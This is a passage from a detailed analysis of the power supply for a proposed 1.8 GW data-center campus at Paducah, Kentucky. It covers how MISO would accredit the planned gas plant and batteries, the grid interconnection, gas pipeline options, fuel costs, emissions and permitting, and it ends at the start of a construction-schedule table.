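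Covering peak hours, as the partners describe, needs far more energy than either of these. Four-hour batteries could run the whole campus for almost six hours, long enough to take it off the grid for most of a hot afternoon and evening. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025) gives reason to think that shorter-duration batteries would often be enough. It estimates that 22 of the largest American power systems could take on 76 GW of new load if the new customers cut their use slightly when supply was tightest, giving up 0.25% of their maximum yearly energy use. The cuts lasted 1.7 hours on average, which two-hour batteries could cover. However, the study did not examine whether local power lines could carry the extra load, and the average doesn't show how long cuts would last on the worst days. In a long cold spell, the grid may be short of power for most of a day or for several days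 in a row, with few hours of cheap electricity for recharging the batteries.

### How MISO would count the gas plant and batteries

Grid operators account for such risks by giving each plant an accredited capacity, the part of its nameplate capacity that they count on when supply is tightest. MISO requires the utilities in its region to have enough accredited capacity to meet their expected share of peak demand plus a reserve. As the campus's wholesale supplier, Big Rivers would presumably need enough to cover the campus's demand as well.

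MISO's *Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (IURC) Summer Reliability Forum* (2026) gives seasonal reserve targets for the year starting June 2026, ranging from 7.9% in summer to 23.4% in spring. The table below shows the requirements for a campus drawing 1.8 GW at the regional peak. The last two columns compare these with the gas plant alone, first with full credit for its 2 GW and then with credit for 78% of that capacity.

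| Season | Reserve target | Accredited capacity needed | Gas plant at 100% credit | Gas plant at 78% credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 7.9% | 1.94 GW | 0.06 GW over | 0.38 GW short |
| Fall | 11.6% | 2.01 GW | 0.01 GW short | 0.45 GW short |
| Winter | 18.9% | 2.14 GW | 0.14 GW short | 0.58 GW short |
| Spring | 23.4% | 2.22 GW | 0.22 GW short | 0.66 GW short |

Under these targets, the gas plant's surplus would disappear in three of the four seasons even if MISO gave it full credit, which MISO is unlikely to give any plant. There could still be a surplus if the campus load were lower. At 80% of the maximum load, the winter requirement would fall to about 1.71 GW, which the gas plant could meet with 86% credit.

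The 78% comes from PJM, the grid operator east of MISO. Goggin (2026), an energy analyst, testified in March that PJM counts combined-cycle plants at 78% of nameplate capacity and simple combustion turbines at 67%. If NextEra chose simple turbines, 2 GW would count as only 1.34 GW at PJM's rate.

Gas plants lose credit mainly because many of them can fail in the same cold weather, when equipment freezes and some plants cannot get fuel. In its reliability study for 2025–26, MISO modeled extra breakdowns of coal and gas plants in extreme cold. Including them raised its estimate of the capacity the region needed in winter by 7,265 MW and did not change the summer estimate. Goggin reports that gas plants in the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator to the west, delivered 43% of their credited capacity during the power cuts of Winter Storm Uri in 2021 and 82% in two later storms.

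MISO is changing how it accredits power plants before the Paducah gas plant could open. From the 2028–29 planning year, it will use a method called Direct Loss of Load, which ESIG, an association of grid engineers, describes in its slides *Load weather and renewables in probabilistic modeling*. MISO will first simulate the grid under many combinations of weather and breakdowns, pick out the hours when the system is most likely to run short, and measure how much each class of plant contributes in those hours. It will then divide each class's total among the individual plants based on their records in actual high-risk hours. According to Robinson's *Resource Accreditation Reform in MISO*, MISO collects up to 65 such hours a season, counting only those in which the system's spare margin was 25% or less.

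A plant that breaks down in a few bad hours could therefore lose credit even if it runs well for the rest of the year. A new plant has no operating record, so its early credit should depend mostly on how other plants in its class perform.

The new method will also change the requirement, so the last column of the table is too pessimistic. PJM already uses a similar method. Because that method discounts every plant more heavily, PJM requires less accredited capacity for each gigawatt of peak demand, about 0.93 GW in recent auctions. Under that method, the campus would need roughly 1.67 GW and the gas plant would count as 1.56 GW, a shortfall of only about 0.1 GW. MISO will also set separate values for each season, so a combined-cycle plant will probably be credited with more than 78% of its capacity in summer, when the cold-weather failures do not occur.

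Even on the table's harsher figures, the batteries could make up the difference if MISO credited them with only 15% of their nameplate capacity in summer and about 25% in spring. Under its existing rules, MISO counts the power that a battery can sustain for four hours, so 2.6 GW of two-hour batteries would count as at most 1.3 GW and four-hour batteries as up to 2.6 GW. Its new method should suit batteries too. It rewards storage that can discharge on demand in the riskiest hours, according to Energy Central's *MISO's new method for capacity accreditation benefits storage more than solar*.

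With 1.3 GW of credit for the batteries and 1.56 GW for the gas plant, the project would have 2.86 GW of accredited capacity, at least 0.6 GW more than the campus needs in any season. The project would therefore probably still have a surplus after accreditation, but the surplus comes from the batteries, which don't generate electricity. Four-hour batteries with about 86% credit could meet the requirement in every season without the gas plant. That may be one reason NextEra plans so many of them and wants them first.

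This credit could shrink as companies build more batteries. A region's first batteries can cover its short evening peaks, but the remaining shortages tend to last longer than batteries can run, so each new battery adds less. PJM, whose main concern is long winter shortages, has recently credited four-hour batteries with 50% to 60% of nameplate capacity.

Extra capacity at Paducah would help the region. *MISO Resource Adequacy Needs and Impacts of the Proposed ERAS Process* (2025), by the economics consultancy Brattle, argued that earlier studies had overstated MISO's needs, but still estimated that the region would need 10 to 20 GW of new accredited capacity by the start of the 2028–29 planning year. According to MISO, the zone covering most of Indiana and Big Rivers' part of Kentucky had to import about 2.7 GW of capacity in the auction for summer 2026. The whole MISO region finished about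 4.5 GW above its summer target, and a 1.8 GW campus with no new supply would use up more than 40% of that margin.

However, NextEra cannot count the same battery capacity twice. If the batteries lower the campus's draw at the regional peak, Big Rivers will need less accredited capacity to serve it, but that battery capacity will not be available to the rest of the grid. The fact sheet promises both lower campus demand at peak times and more dispatchable capacity for the grid. The batteries may be large enough to do some of each, and the power contracts would have to set how much of their output the campus could claim when supply is tightest.

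## How the campus and power plants would connect to the grid

The gas plant would feed the public transmission network, so the campus would share NextEra's output with other users. The partners describe the plant and batteries as dedicated to the campus. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the campus would be less independent of the grid than "dedicated" suggests.

### What "dedicated" and "grid-connected" mean

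NextEra would build the gas plant and batteries, which the joint release from Brookfield and its partners describes as "paid for and built specifically for the project". They are "dedicated" to the campus in that sense, but this does not mean that their power would go only to the campus. The gas plant, which the Department of Energy calls "grid-connected", would send its power into the shared network under MISO's direction.

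With a private supply, the power plant is behind the customer's meter, meaning on the customer's side of the point where the utility measures its sales. The customer then buys from the utility only the power it needs beyond what the plant makes. With the right controls, the customer can keep running when the grid fails.

The announced roles at Paducah suggest that most of the campus's power would pass through the utilities' meters. Big Rivers would supply the campus at wholesale and Jackson Purchase at retail, and neither would have much to sell otherwise. This arrangement would let the campus draw on the whole regional grid when a turbine stops, but it would also expose the campus to the grid's shortages. In an emergency, MISO can order utilities to disconnect customers, and having a dedicated plant running at full power would not by itself exempt the campus.

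### From NextEra's plant to the campus

The table shows the path of one megawatt-hour from the gas plant to the campus. The partners have announced who would supply the power and who would receive it, but not how it would be bought and sold in between.

| Step | What would happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | NextEra's plant feeds power into the transmission network | Announced, without a substation or voltage |
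| Dispatch | MISO sets the plant's output and pays the market price for it | Inferred from MISO's usual practice |
| Purchase | Big Rivers buys power for the campus from the market, from NextEra under contract, or both | Inferred |
| Wholesale delivery | Big Rivers supplies Jackson Purchase | Announced |
| Retail sale | Jackson Purchase meters the power and bills the campus | Retail service announced; metering point inferred |

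According to Big Rivers Electric Corporation's *Responses to Commission Staff's Second Request for Information* (2026), once one of the cooperative's own generating units is warmed up and ready, MISO uses an automated dispatch system to tell it how much power to produce. NextEra's plant would presumably receive the same kind of instruction.

MISO sets a separate price at each point where power enters or leaves the network. Prices at two points diverge when the lines between them are full, and they also differ slightly because the wires lose energy. If the price at the campus averaged $2 a megawatt-hour more than the price at the plant, the difference on 1.8 GW would come to $3,600 an hour, or about $32 million a year. NextEra can avoid most of that risk by connecting the plant and the campus at the same substation. The Paducah American Energy Hub says only that the energy equipment will be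 nearby.

Electricity flows along every available path, with more of it taking the paths with lower impedance, regardless of these contracts. If the plant stood next to the campus, most of its output would physically go there, even if someone else had bought it.

The campus would almost certainly connect directly to the high-voltage network. Local cooperatives such as Jackson Purchase distribute electricity at voltages suited to homes and small businesses, and 1.8 GW is far too much for their lines. Jackson Purchase would probably handle only the metering, billing and retail contract.

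Its right to serve the campus may also need to be settled. Kentucky gives each retail electricity supplier an exclusive territory, and the Paducah site lies outside all of them, according to a procurement website's summary of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*. The Public Service Commission could address this when it reviews the power service agreement.

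### The campus compared with Big Rivers

Big Rivers Electric Corporation (2026) told the commission that its three member cooperatives serve 22 counties. The cooperatives' combined peak demand is probably below 1 GW, because Big Rivers has to cover that peak and keep a reserve with the 1,114 MW it has available. If so, the campus would raise the peak that Big Rivers has to plan for to roughly three times its current level or more.

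Big Rivers used to supply two aluminum smelters, one until 2013 and the other until 2014, which together drew about 850 MW. The campus would draw more than twice as much at a single site at the far western end of Big Rivers' territory.

### Separate studies for power plants and customers

Power lines can be overloaded by the power a new plant sends into the grid or by the power a new customer draws from it. Grid planners therefore study new generation and new demand separately, even when one company wants both for the same project.

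To connect a power plant, the developer applies to MISO and chooses between two kinds of service. Energy service lets the plant sell power when the lines have room. Network service requires enough transmission for the plant's power to reach customers across the region when supply is tight. NextEra would probably want network service, because it is the usual route to full capacity credit.

MISO then studies groups of applications in phases. MISO's report on the first phase of its 2022 group covers only steady flows of power and finds that the projects need significant upgrades. The second phase adds the effects on neighboring grids, the currents that short circuits would produce and the network's stability after a disturbance. Developers can drop out between phases, which may change the upgrades that the others need, so MISO has to recalculate them. That is one reason the ordinary process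 is slow. Modo Energy's *MISO ERAS Cycle 4* says its studies take three years or longer.

When a customer wants to connect to the grid, the local transmission owner, presumably Big Rivers at Paducah, normally does the first study. Engineers add the new demand to a computer model of the network, then remove one line, transformer or generator at a time to see whether anything else overloads or the voltage falls too far. They also test what happens if a second piece of equipment fails after operators have adjusted to the first loss.

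MISO reviews the grid projects from such studies in an annual plan. If the customer cannot wait, MISO can review them sooner under an expedited process. It used this process for a 40-megawatt customer of Glencoe Light & Power that needed a new substation, a connection to a 115-kilovolt line and capacitors to hold up the voltage, at a cost of $6.5 million (MISO, 2025). The Paducah campus would draw 45 times as much power as that customer.

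The order of construction at Paducah makes the two studies hard to combine. The campus could open in 2028 and the gas plant in 2032 at the earliest, so the customer study has to cover an initial period when all the power comes from elsewhere. The plant study could include the campus as a nearby user, which would leave only 0.2 GW to travel farther. But if the campus were late or half empty, the lines would need to carry away much more. Planning for both possibilities would probably require stronger lines than the finished project needs on a normal day.

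### NextEra's request for a battery

MISO created the Expedited Resource Addition Study (ERAS) as a faster route to grid connection for power plants the region urgently needs. According to Megaproject, applicants must show a need for the plant, be able to start running it within three to six years, and have the support of a body such as a state utility commission. MISO capped the program at 68 projects and will close it on 31 August 2027.

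NextEra has used this route for at least one battery that it ties to Paducah. On 8 May 2026, almost 12 weeks before the campus announcement, its subsidiary Tradewater Energy Storage asked the Kentucky commission for the required support. The letter, attached to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Staff Opinion 2026-002* (2026), cites the Department of Energy's request for offers at Paducah and describes the battery as one part of a portfolio for data centers, with demand starting as early as 2028 and gas plants following in the early 2030s. NextEra argued that the battery would let the data center meet its capacity obligations without expensive purchases in MISO's market.

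The commission's executive director signed the form four days later, confirming that the new demand was valid and not already in another plan before the commission. The form explicitly does not approve the battery, its cost or its construction, and the staff's opinion does not bind the commissioners.

The battery has since become smaller. The American Public Power Association, a trade group for community-owned utilities, listed it at 230 MW in May, when MISO announced its fourth group of expedited projects, and at 155 MW in September, in an account of the fifth group. It probably moved from one group to the next, but neither list gives a reason for the change or a county for the project. The name suggests a site near the Tradewater River, which joins the Ohio roughly 40 miles northeast of Paducah.

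The 155 MW battery would provide about 6% of the 2.6 GW announced for Paducah. NextEra has four larger batteries in the September group, totaling 1,750 MW. Three are in Indiana and one is in Louisiana, and nothing on the list connects them with the campus. Neither list includes a gas plant in Kentucky, and the partners' announcements do not mention a grid application for one.

MISO began studying the fifth group on 1 September. NextEra said in its letter that it expected an agreement within 90 days of a study, so the Tradewater battery could have one around the end of 2026. The September group filled the places open to utilities and independent developers, according to Modo Energy's *MISO ERAS Cycle 5* (2026), so any project NextEra has not yet submitted can enter only if another withdraws. Eight projects totaling 6.6 GW had withdrawn by May.

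If the gas plant entered the ordinary process at the end of 2026, a three-year study would finish at the end of 2029. That could still allow a 2032 opening, with little room for delay. The timing would be a bigger problem for the other 2.4 GW of batteries, because the same study would end well after their earliest date of 2028. NextEra may already have places in the ordinary queue for some of them. It could also install batteries that charge from the grid but serve only the campus, which might avoid the generator study because they would never send power to the grid. These batteries could lower the campus's demand at busy times, but they could not supply the surplus that the partners promise the grid.

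The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, approved the expedited program in 2025 and refused to reconsider in 2026. Clean Wisconsin and others have challenged that approval in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to FERC's page on the case. A ruling against the program could disrupt projects that do not yet have a signed agreement.

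### Federal rules for large customers

FERC has required standard procedures for connecting power plants since 2003, but states and local utilities have traditionally decided how to connect customers. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write national rules for customers above 20 MW that connect directly to interstate transmission. At 1.8 GW, the Paducah campus would be 90 times that threshold.

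Wright's proposal would have grid planners study a large customer together with any power plant that shares its connection point. It would also speed up studies for customers that agree to reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. Both ideas would suit Paducah, where the gas plant could offset most of the campus's demand and the batteries could cover brief cuts in grid power. The joint study would help only if NextEra connected its plant at the same point as the campus.

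A federal rule might affect Paducah indirectly, because MISO controls the use of Big Rivers' transmission lines under rules that FERC must approve. FERC has little direct authority over cooperatives that, like Big Rivers, have borrowed from the federal rural utilities program. Kentucky would keep its authority over the retail contract in any case.

MISO (2026) told FERC in May that transmission and generation are both "critical enablers" for connecting large customers. It was answering a complaint from ITC, a company that owns transmission lines. Faster studies of power plants will not connect a campus to the grid sooner if its transmission lines are late.

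### What remains of the enrichment plant's power supply

The partners say the site is "already equipped with transmission capacity" for a project of this size. It had enough capacity when the enrichment plant was running. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Downsizing 'Atomic City'* (2021) says the plant had four switchyards, the fenced areas where high-voltage lines meet and transformers lower the voltage. Together they could handle up to 3,000 MW, enough for a city the size of Nashville, though the plant's actual demand may never have reached that level.

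The U.S. Department of Energy has since taken all four switchyards out of service, the last in early 2021. By then the cleanup needed only about 12 MW. The department's *Wetland Assessment for Proposed Tennessee Valley Authority Substation and Associated Transmission Lines* (2019) describes the old equipment as nearly 70 years old and at the end of its useful life. The department rejected an upgrade as economically infeasible. Instead, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, built a small 161 kV substation for the cleanup.

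The department gave a lower figure for the site's capacity when it was looking for developers. At an information day in December 2025, its site lead, April Ladd, said the site could support over 500 MW for a data center, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Paducah data center presentation attracts big crowd* (2026). NextEra and Big Rivers both sent people to the event. The summary of the U.S. Department of Energy's offer papers also gives a figure of 82 MW for an easy upgrade.

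| Supply at the site | Capacity | Share of the campus's 1.8 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Four old switchyards, now out of service | Up to 3,000 MW | 167% |
| TVA substation, as planned in 2019 | Up to 40 MW | 2% |
| After an easy upgrade | 82 MW | 5% |
| Potential supply for a data center | Over 500 MW | At least 28% |

The 500 MW figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that the site is ready for 1.8 GW, though it may be cautious and came without an explanation of what work it would take. In the joint release itself, Big Rivers' chief executive, Don Gulley, refers to the "infrastructure investments required for this project".

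TVA's remaining 161 kV lines run east and west of the site, along corridors that utilities have already cleared. When TVA rerouted its lines around the old switchyards, it kept the connections between the surrounding parts of the network. A developer that can expand or rebuild lines in these corridors avoids much of the trouble of finding a new route. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* calls grid connections and access to transmission the largest potential weakness of big new power projects, and cites Paducah's existing infrastructure as a reason to prefer the site.

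Bringing in 1.8 GW at 161 kV would take roughly five to seven lines, plus at least one spare so that the campus could keep running if a line failed. A line can carry power equal to about 1.73 times its voltage times its current, so a 161 kV line delivers about 280 MW at 1,000 amperes, or about 420 MW with heavier wires at 1,500 amperes. Engineers might prefer fewer lines at 345 or 500 kV, but those would need new substations and probably wider corridors.

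In the July announcement, the department said NextEra plans to "upgrade existing transmission infrastructure" but described no other transmission work. The partners have not named a line or substation, or given a voltage, cost or completion date.

### Neighboring grids around Paducah

Much of the enrichment plant's power came from nearby stations. TVA built the Shawnee coal plant beside the Ohio River in the 1950s, largely to supply the enrichment plant. Shawnee's nine active units can generate more than 1,100 MW, according to TVA's *Shawnee Fossil Plant*. Across the river at Joppa, Illinois, a group of utilities formed Electric Energy, Inc. to supply the enrichment plant from a coal plant of about 1,000 MW, with lines over the Ohio into Kentucky.

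The Joppa plant closed in 2022. Shawnee still runs, but it now serves TVA's other customers. The old switchyards could handle 3,000 MW partly because these plants were so close, and new long-distance lines alone may not match that supply. NextEra's gas plant would restore a large local source of power, but it would open about four years after the campus could.

The site also sits where several separately run grids meet. Big Rivers and the utilities across the river in southern Illinois belong to MISO. TVA runs its own grid outside MISO. Kentucky Utilities, an investor-owned company that held a share of the Joppa plant, also has lines in western Kentucky. It left MISO in 2006 and operates its grid with its sister company in Louisville.

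The site's existing substation connects to TVA, but Big Rivers, which would supply the campus, is a member of MISO. Big Rivers already serves McCracken County and has its own lines there. For a load this large, it would have to build much stronger connections, arrange to use TVA's lines, or do some of both. TVA is not among the partners, and the announcements don't mention a role for it.

Even if Big Rivers built everything itself, power flowing to the campus from elsewhere in MISO would spread onto TVA's and Kentucky Utilities' lines, because the networks are physically joined. Both companies would check whether the new flows overloaded their equipment and could ask for upgrades to it.

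### A sudden loss of the campus or a generator

Supply and demand on the grid have to match from second to second. If a 1 GW unit at Paducah suddenly went offline, generators across the eastern United States and Canada would slow slightly and then automatically raise their output. MISO would call on reserve plants and normally have 15 minutes to restore the balance. It already plans for the loss of bigger units, such as the 1.4 GW Grand Gulf nuclear reactor in Mississippi.

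The greater danger would be local, because the campus would keep drawing 1.8 GW and the lines into Paducah would have to replace the failed unit's output. If they could not, other lines might overload or the voltage might drop far enough to disconnect more equipment. NextEra could limit the damage by connecting its units to separate sections of the substation, so that one fault could not shut down the whole plant.

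If the campus suddenly stopped drawing power, the lines would have to carry an extra 1.8 GW away from Paducah. With the gas plant at full output and the batteries idle, the outflow would jump from 0.2 GW to 2 GW. If the batteries were also discharging at full power, it would jump from 2.8 GW to 4.6 GW. Lines sized for the usual surplus could not carry the extra power for long.

Before the gas plant opened, the problem would instead be high voltage. Heavily loaded lines need capacitors to hold up the voltage at the far end. If the campus stopped drawing power, those capacitors would push the voltage too high until automatic equipment switched them off, and the surge could damage or disconnect other customers' equipment.

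Grid operators often handle such risks with automatic schemes. If the campus disconnected, the scheme could shut down a gas turbine or start charging the batteries. If a turbine failed, it could discharge the batteries or tell the data center to pause some computing. The campus would also need protective settings that keep it connected through brief dips in voltage. Federal reliability standards have long required this of most large power plants but not of customers, so Big Rivers would probably have to write the requirement into the campus's contract.

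## Gas supply, fuel cost and emissions

A 2 GW gas plant needs a large pipeline connection as well as a grid connection, but the partners have disclosed almost nothing about the pipeline. They named no pipeline company, gas supplier or fuel contract in their July 2026 announcements. The joint release from NextEra Energy and its partners lists the site's existing transmission capacity, water infrastructure, fiber connections, roads and land, but no gas line.

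Apparently no gas contract or pipeline application for the plant had become public by early December, though NextEra may have made private arrangements. Interstate pipeline companies publish a quarterly list of customers that have reserved capacity, but an agreement to use an unbuilt pipeline can stay private until the pipeline company asks FERC for permission to build it.

### How much gas the plant would burn

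Buyers pay for gas by its heat content, usually measured in millions of British thermal units (Btu). A new combined-cycle plant burns about 6.4 million Btu of gas for each megawatt-hour it generates. Simple gas turbines burn roughly 50% more, and the table uses an assumed figure of 9.5 million Btu. At full power, 2 GW of either type would generate 48,000 megawatt-hours a day.

| Plant type | Gas per megawatt-hour | Gas per day at full power | Volume per day |
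|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle | 6.4 million Btu | 307,000 million Btu | 0.30 billion cubic feet |
| Simple turbines | 9.5 million Btu | 456,000 million Btu | 0.44 billion cubic feet |

Kentucky uses roughly 1 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day, so even the more efficient plant would raise the state's consumption by nearly a third. The state already uses almost four times as much gas as it produces, according to TC Energy's *A partner in progress in Kentucky*, so the plant's fuel would have to come through an interstate pipeline.

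### Pipelines near Paducah

The Texas Gas Transmission pipeline runs from the Louisiana coast to Ohio and already supplies the Paducah area. GridInfo's *PPS Power Plant No 1* lists it as the pipeline for Paducah Power System's small gas plant. Texas Gas Transmission's March 2022 map, *Major Receipt and Delivery Points*, shows that plant and factories at Calvert City, about 25 miles east of the campus site.

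The whole Texas Gas system can carry about 2.8 billion cubic feet a day, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Texas Gas Transmission Pipeline*, which takes the figure from company filings of the mid-2000s. NextEra's plant would need about 11% of that with combined-cycle units or 16% with simple-cycle turbines. But capacity varies along the pipeline, and existing customers have reserved much of it. The plant needs spare capacity near Paducah, and Texas Gas's map doesn't show how much there is.

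Energy Transfer's Trunkline pipeline also crosses the far west of Kentucky on its way from the Gulf Coast to Illinois, and it probably passes closer to the campus than the main Texas Gas line does. Trunkline is smaller, with a capacity of about 0.9 billion cubic feet a day, so the Paducah plant would need a third of that. TC Energy's ANR pipeline crosses western Kentucky too, but farther east.

Other Kentucky utilities have recently found room on Texas Gas. In 2023, Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities (LG&E and KU) sought approval for new combined-cycle units, including the one at Mill Creek. Schram (2023) testified for the two companies that they had talked to the pipeline operators and concluded that enough firm capacity would be available. That is encouraging for NextEra, but the Mill Creek unit is only a third the size of the Paducah plant, and developers have proposed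 many more gas plants since then.

### The connecting line

NextEra would also need a lateral, a smaller pipe from the main pipeline to the plant. When Paducah Power planned its plant, it budgeted for 10 miles of pipe from Texas Gas at Palma, a community near Calvert City, according to Electricity Forum's *Utility to boost peak power by 2010*. Pond (2008), reporting for the local public radio station, described a line from Calvert City. The utility expected to run its turbines for less than 1,000 hours a year. A lateral for such a small plant is unlikely to have much spare capacity for a 2 GW plant.

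The line that Texas Gas wants to build for Vistra's Miami Fort power plant, near Cincinnati, is a better guide to the scale of the work. *Dearborn County Lateral Project*, from Texas Gas's parent company, Boardwalk Pipelines, describes about 12 miles of 20-inch pipe that would deliver 265,000 million Btu a day. That would fuel about 1.7 GW of combined-cycle capacity. Paducah would need 16% more gas, and perhaps twice the length of pipe if the gas came from the Calvert City area. A connection to Trunkline could be much shorter.

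Commissioners in Boone County, Kentucky, sent a letter opposing the Miami Fort line, and residents near the route raised environmental concerns (MacDonald, 2026, *Boone County leaders, residents push back on Texas Gas pipeline plan*). FERC (2026) is preparing an environmental review before it decides whether to approve the project.

Even for a lateral of less than a mile at Mill Creek, LG&E and KU planned to drill 500 feet under a railroad and bore under a highway and a coal plant's rail loop. NextEra cannot plan the route of its own lateral in detail until it chooses a site for the plant.

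### Firm and interruptible transportation

A power plant can buy gas from a producer or trader and separately pay a pipeline company to deliver it. With interruptible transportation, the plant pays only when it uses the pipeline, but the pipeline company can refuse to carry the gas whenever customers with reservations need the space. With firm transportation, the plant reserves space and pays for it every day, whether or not it uses it, and the pipeline company cuts service to firm customers last.

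Interruptible service may be enough for a plant that runs only on hot summer afternoons, because pipelines usually have spare capacity when homes need no heating. The Paducah plant would also have to run through the winter, so firm transportation would suit it much better. If the reservation charge were 30 cents per million Btu, reserving enough capacity for full power would cost about $34 million a year, excluding the gas itself.

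Scheduling gas is also difficult because pipeline customers normally do it the day before, while MISO changes its instructions to power plants every five minutes. Some pipelines sell a "no-notice" service that lets customers take gas up to a daily limit without scheduling it first. LG&E told Kentucky's regulators in 2018 that it bought this service from Texas Gas along with ordinary firm transportation. NextEra might need less of it at Paducah than most plant owners do, because the campus would draw power day and night, but it would still need some flexibility for sudden breakdowns and restarts.

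### What happened in Winter Storm Elliott

LG&E and KU had firm transportation in December 2022, but their gas plants still lost output. As Winter Storm Elliott drove temperatures in Kentucky below zero Fahrenheit, equipment problems on the Texas Gas system lowered the pressure in the pipeline that fed the plants. Customers were turning up their heating at the same time, and on the evening of 23 December the utilities imposed rolling blackouts for about four hours.

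Federal investigators later found that frozen wells and equipment had also cut gas production from the Utica shale, mostly in Ohio, by more than half. Texas Gas can carry gas in either direction, from Ohio and Pennsylvania or from Texas and Louisiana. That helps when cold weather hits only one region, but not if a compressor fails between the gas supply and the plant.

A similar failure at Paducah could shut down all 2 GW at once, even if every turbine was working. Fully charged four-hour batteries could run the campus at full load for less than six hours. NextEra could reduce the risk by connecting the plant to both Texas Gas and Trunkline. It could also rent space in an underground storage field, such as one of the several that Texas Gas has in western Kentucky and Indiana. Storage protects against a shortage at the wells, but the gas still has to reach the plant through a working pipeline.

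Fuel oil stored at the plant is the surest protection against a loss of gas supply, if NextEra buys turbines that can burn it. At full power the plant would burn about 2.2 million gallons a day, so a three-day supply would fill several big tanks. Trucks carry about 8,000 gallons each and could not easily replace the oil that fast, but the Ohio River is close enough for barges. The partners have not said whether the plant would have backup fuel or a second pipeline, either of which would make their claim of dependable power more convincing.

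### What NextEra brings as a gas buyer

NextEra knows the gas business well. Its utility, Florida Power & Light, burns more gas than almost any other American utility, and its trading arm buys and sells gas around the country. NextEra also owns part of the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which runs from West Virginia to Virginia, and part of Sabal Trail, which supplies Florida. In December 2025 it agreed to buy Symmetry Energy Solutions, which supplies gas to businesses in more than 30 states.

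Marcellus Drilling News reported in October 2026 that NextEra had spent more than $1 billion that year on its stakes in shale wells. Ketchum has told analysts that the company can build new gas lines for data center campuses, according to Utility Dive.

This experience should help NextEra get a good price and negotiate with pipeline companies. It does less to solve the local problem, because neither the Mountain Valley nor the Sabal Trail pipeline comes near Paducah. NextEra's wells also wouldn't automatically protect the campus from expensive gas. When prices rise, the wells earn more for NextEra's shareholders, and the campus would benefit only if NextEra shared some of that gain through the power contract.

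### What a change in the gas price would cost

Each $1 increase in the price of gas per million Btu would add $6.40 to the cost of generating a megawatt-hour at Paducah. The yearly cost depends on how much the plant runs. The table also lists the carbon dioxide from burning the gas, calculated at the standard rate of 53 kilograms per million Btu.

| How much the plant runs | Electricity per year | Cost of each $1 rise | Carbon dioxide per year |
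|---|---|---|---|
| Full power all year | 17.5 TWh | $112 million | 5.9 million tonnes |
| Enough to match a constant 1.8 GW load | 15.8 TWh | $101 million | 5.4 million tonnes |
| 85% of its maximum | 14.9 TWh | $95 million | 5.1 million tonnes |
| 60% of its maximum | 10.5 TWh | $67 million | 3.6 million tonnes |

Natural gas at Henry Hub, the Louisiana trading point that sets the national benchmark price, averaged about $6.45 per million Btu in 2022, $2.20 in 2024 and $3.50 in 2025. A plant matching the campus's full load would have spent about $650 million a year on gas at the 2022 price and $220 million at the 2024 price, not including transportation.

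In January 2026, the US Energy Information Administration forecast that the gas price would average just under $3.50 that year and just under $4.60 in 2027, as new export terminals increased demand for American gas. At $4.60, the same plant would spend about $460 million a year on fuel. The agency revises this forecast every month, and the forecast ends years before the plant could open. A buyer can fix the price of gas fairly easily for the next few years, but fixing it for the 25 or more years the plant might run is much harder.

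If NextEra sold the plant's output at market prices, it would have some protection against rising gas prices. Gas plants often set the price of electricity, so electricity prices usually rise when gas prices do. The campus would be buying the power, so it would not be protected unless its contract put the fuel risk on NextEra.

### Carbon dioxide and methane

If the plant generated as much electricity as the campus would use at constant full load, it would emit about 5.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is about what 1.2 million American cars emit, or roughly a tenth of the emissions from Kentucky's existing power plants. Generating the same electricity would emit about 8 million tonnes with simple-cycle turbines and around 15 million with a coal plant.

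These figures leave out gas that escapes before it reaches the plant. Natural gas is mostly methane, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down in the air within about a decade. Researchers disagree about how much escapes from wells, processing plants and pipelines. The Environmental Protection Agency's national inventory implies a little over 1% of production. Alvarez and colleagues estimated 2.3% in a 2018 study in *Science*, and Sherwin and colleagues found about 3% in 2024 after surveying six producing regions from aircraft.

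The next table shows how much methane would leak at rates of 1% and 3% from the gas needed for a constant 1.8 GW. The leaked methane is given as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over 100 years and over 20 years.

| Share of gas that leaks | Methane per year | Carbon dioxide equivalent, 100 years | Carbon dioxide equivalent, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,000 tonnes | 0.5 million tonnes | 1.5 million tonnes |
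| 3% | 55,000 tonnes | 1.6 million tonnes | 4.5 million tonnes |

Upstream leaks could add between 10% and 30% to the plant's warming effect over a century and nearly double it over 20 years. The upper estimates are probably too high for Paducah, since they include leaks from wells drilled mainly for oil. Sherwin and colleagues found leak rates below 1% in one gas-rich region and nearly 10% in an oil-producing one. Texas Gas could deliver fuel from either kind of region, so NextEra could lower these emissions by choosing suppliers with low leak rates.

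### Federal limits on carbon emissions

In 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency set carbon limits for new gas plants that run more than 40% of the time. A large plant could at first emit up to 800 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. From 2032, the limit would fall to 100 pounds, which in practice means capturing about 90% of the carbon dioxide and storing it underground. The Paducah plant would emit about 750 pounds, which meets the first limit but not the second, which would take effect the year the plant is due to open.

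In June 2025, under the Trump administration, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed repealing all its carbon limits for power plants, arguing that American plants do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution. If a repeal survived in court, Paducah would face no federal carbon limit, and Kentucky has none of its own. The partners have announced no plans for carbon capture. The Paducah American Energy Hub fact sheet mentions only "the potential for additional advanced energy technologies in the future".

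A later administration could bring the limits back. Under the Clean Air Act, a new standard applies to any plant whose construction starts after the EPA proposes the standard. A plant due in 2032 would probably start construction in 2028 or 2029, and the next president takes office in January 2029. If construction were delayed past that date, NextEra could have to add carbon capture to a plant designed without it.

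## Permits, land, water and the construction schedule

NextEra could not open the gas plant much before 2032 even if it signed a customer today, because it still has to choose a site, obtain several permits and get turbines, which manufacturers sell years in advance. The partners expect the plant to start "as early as 2032", and the Paducah American Energy Hub website lists 2032 as the completion date for the whole project, "subject to change".

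### The steps to a 2032 opening

The table works backward from a mid-2032 opening. The partners have not published a schedule this detailed, so the durations are estimates based on typical American projects.

| Step | Estimated time | When NextEra would need to do it |
|---|---|---|
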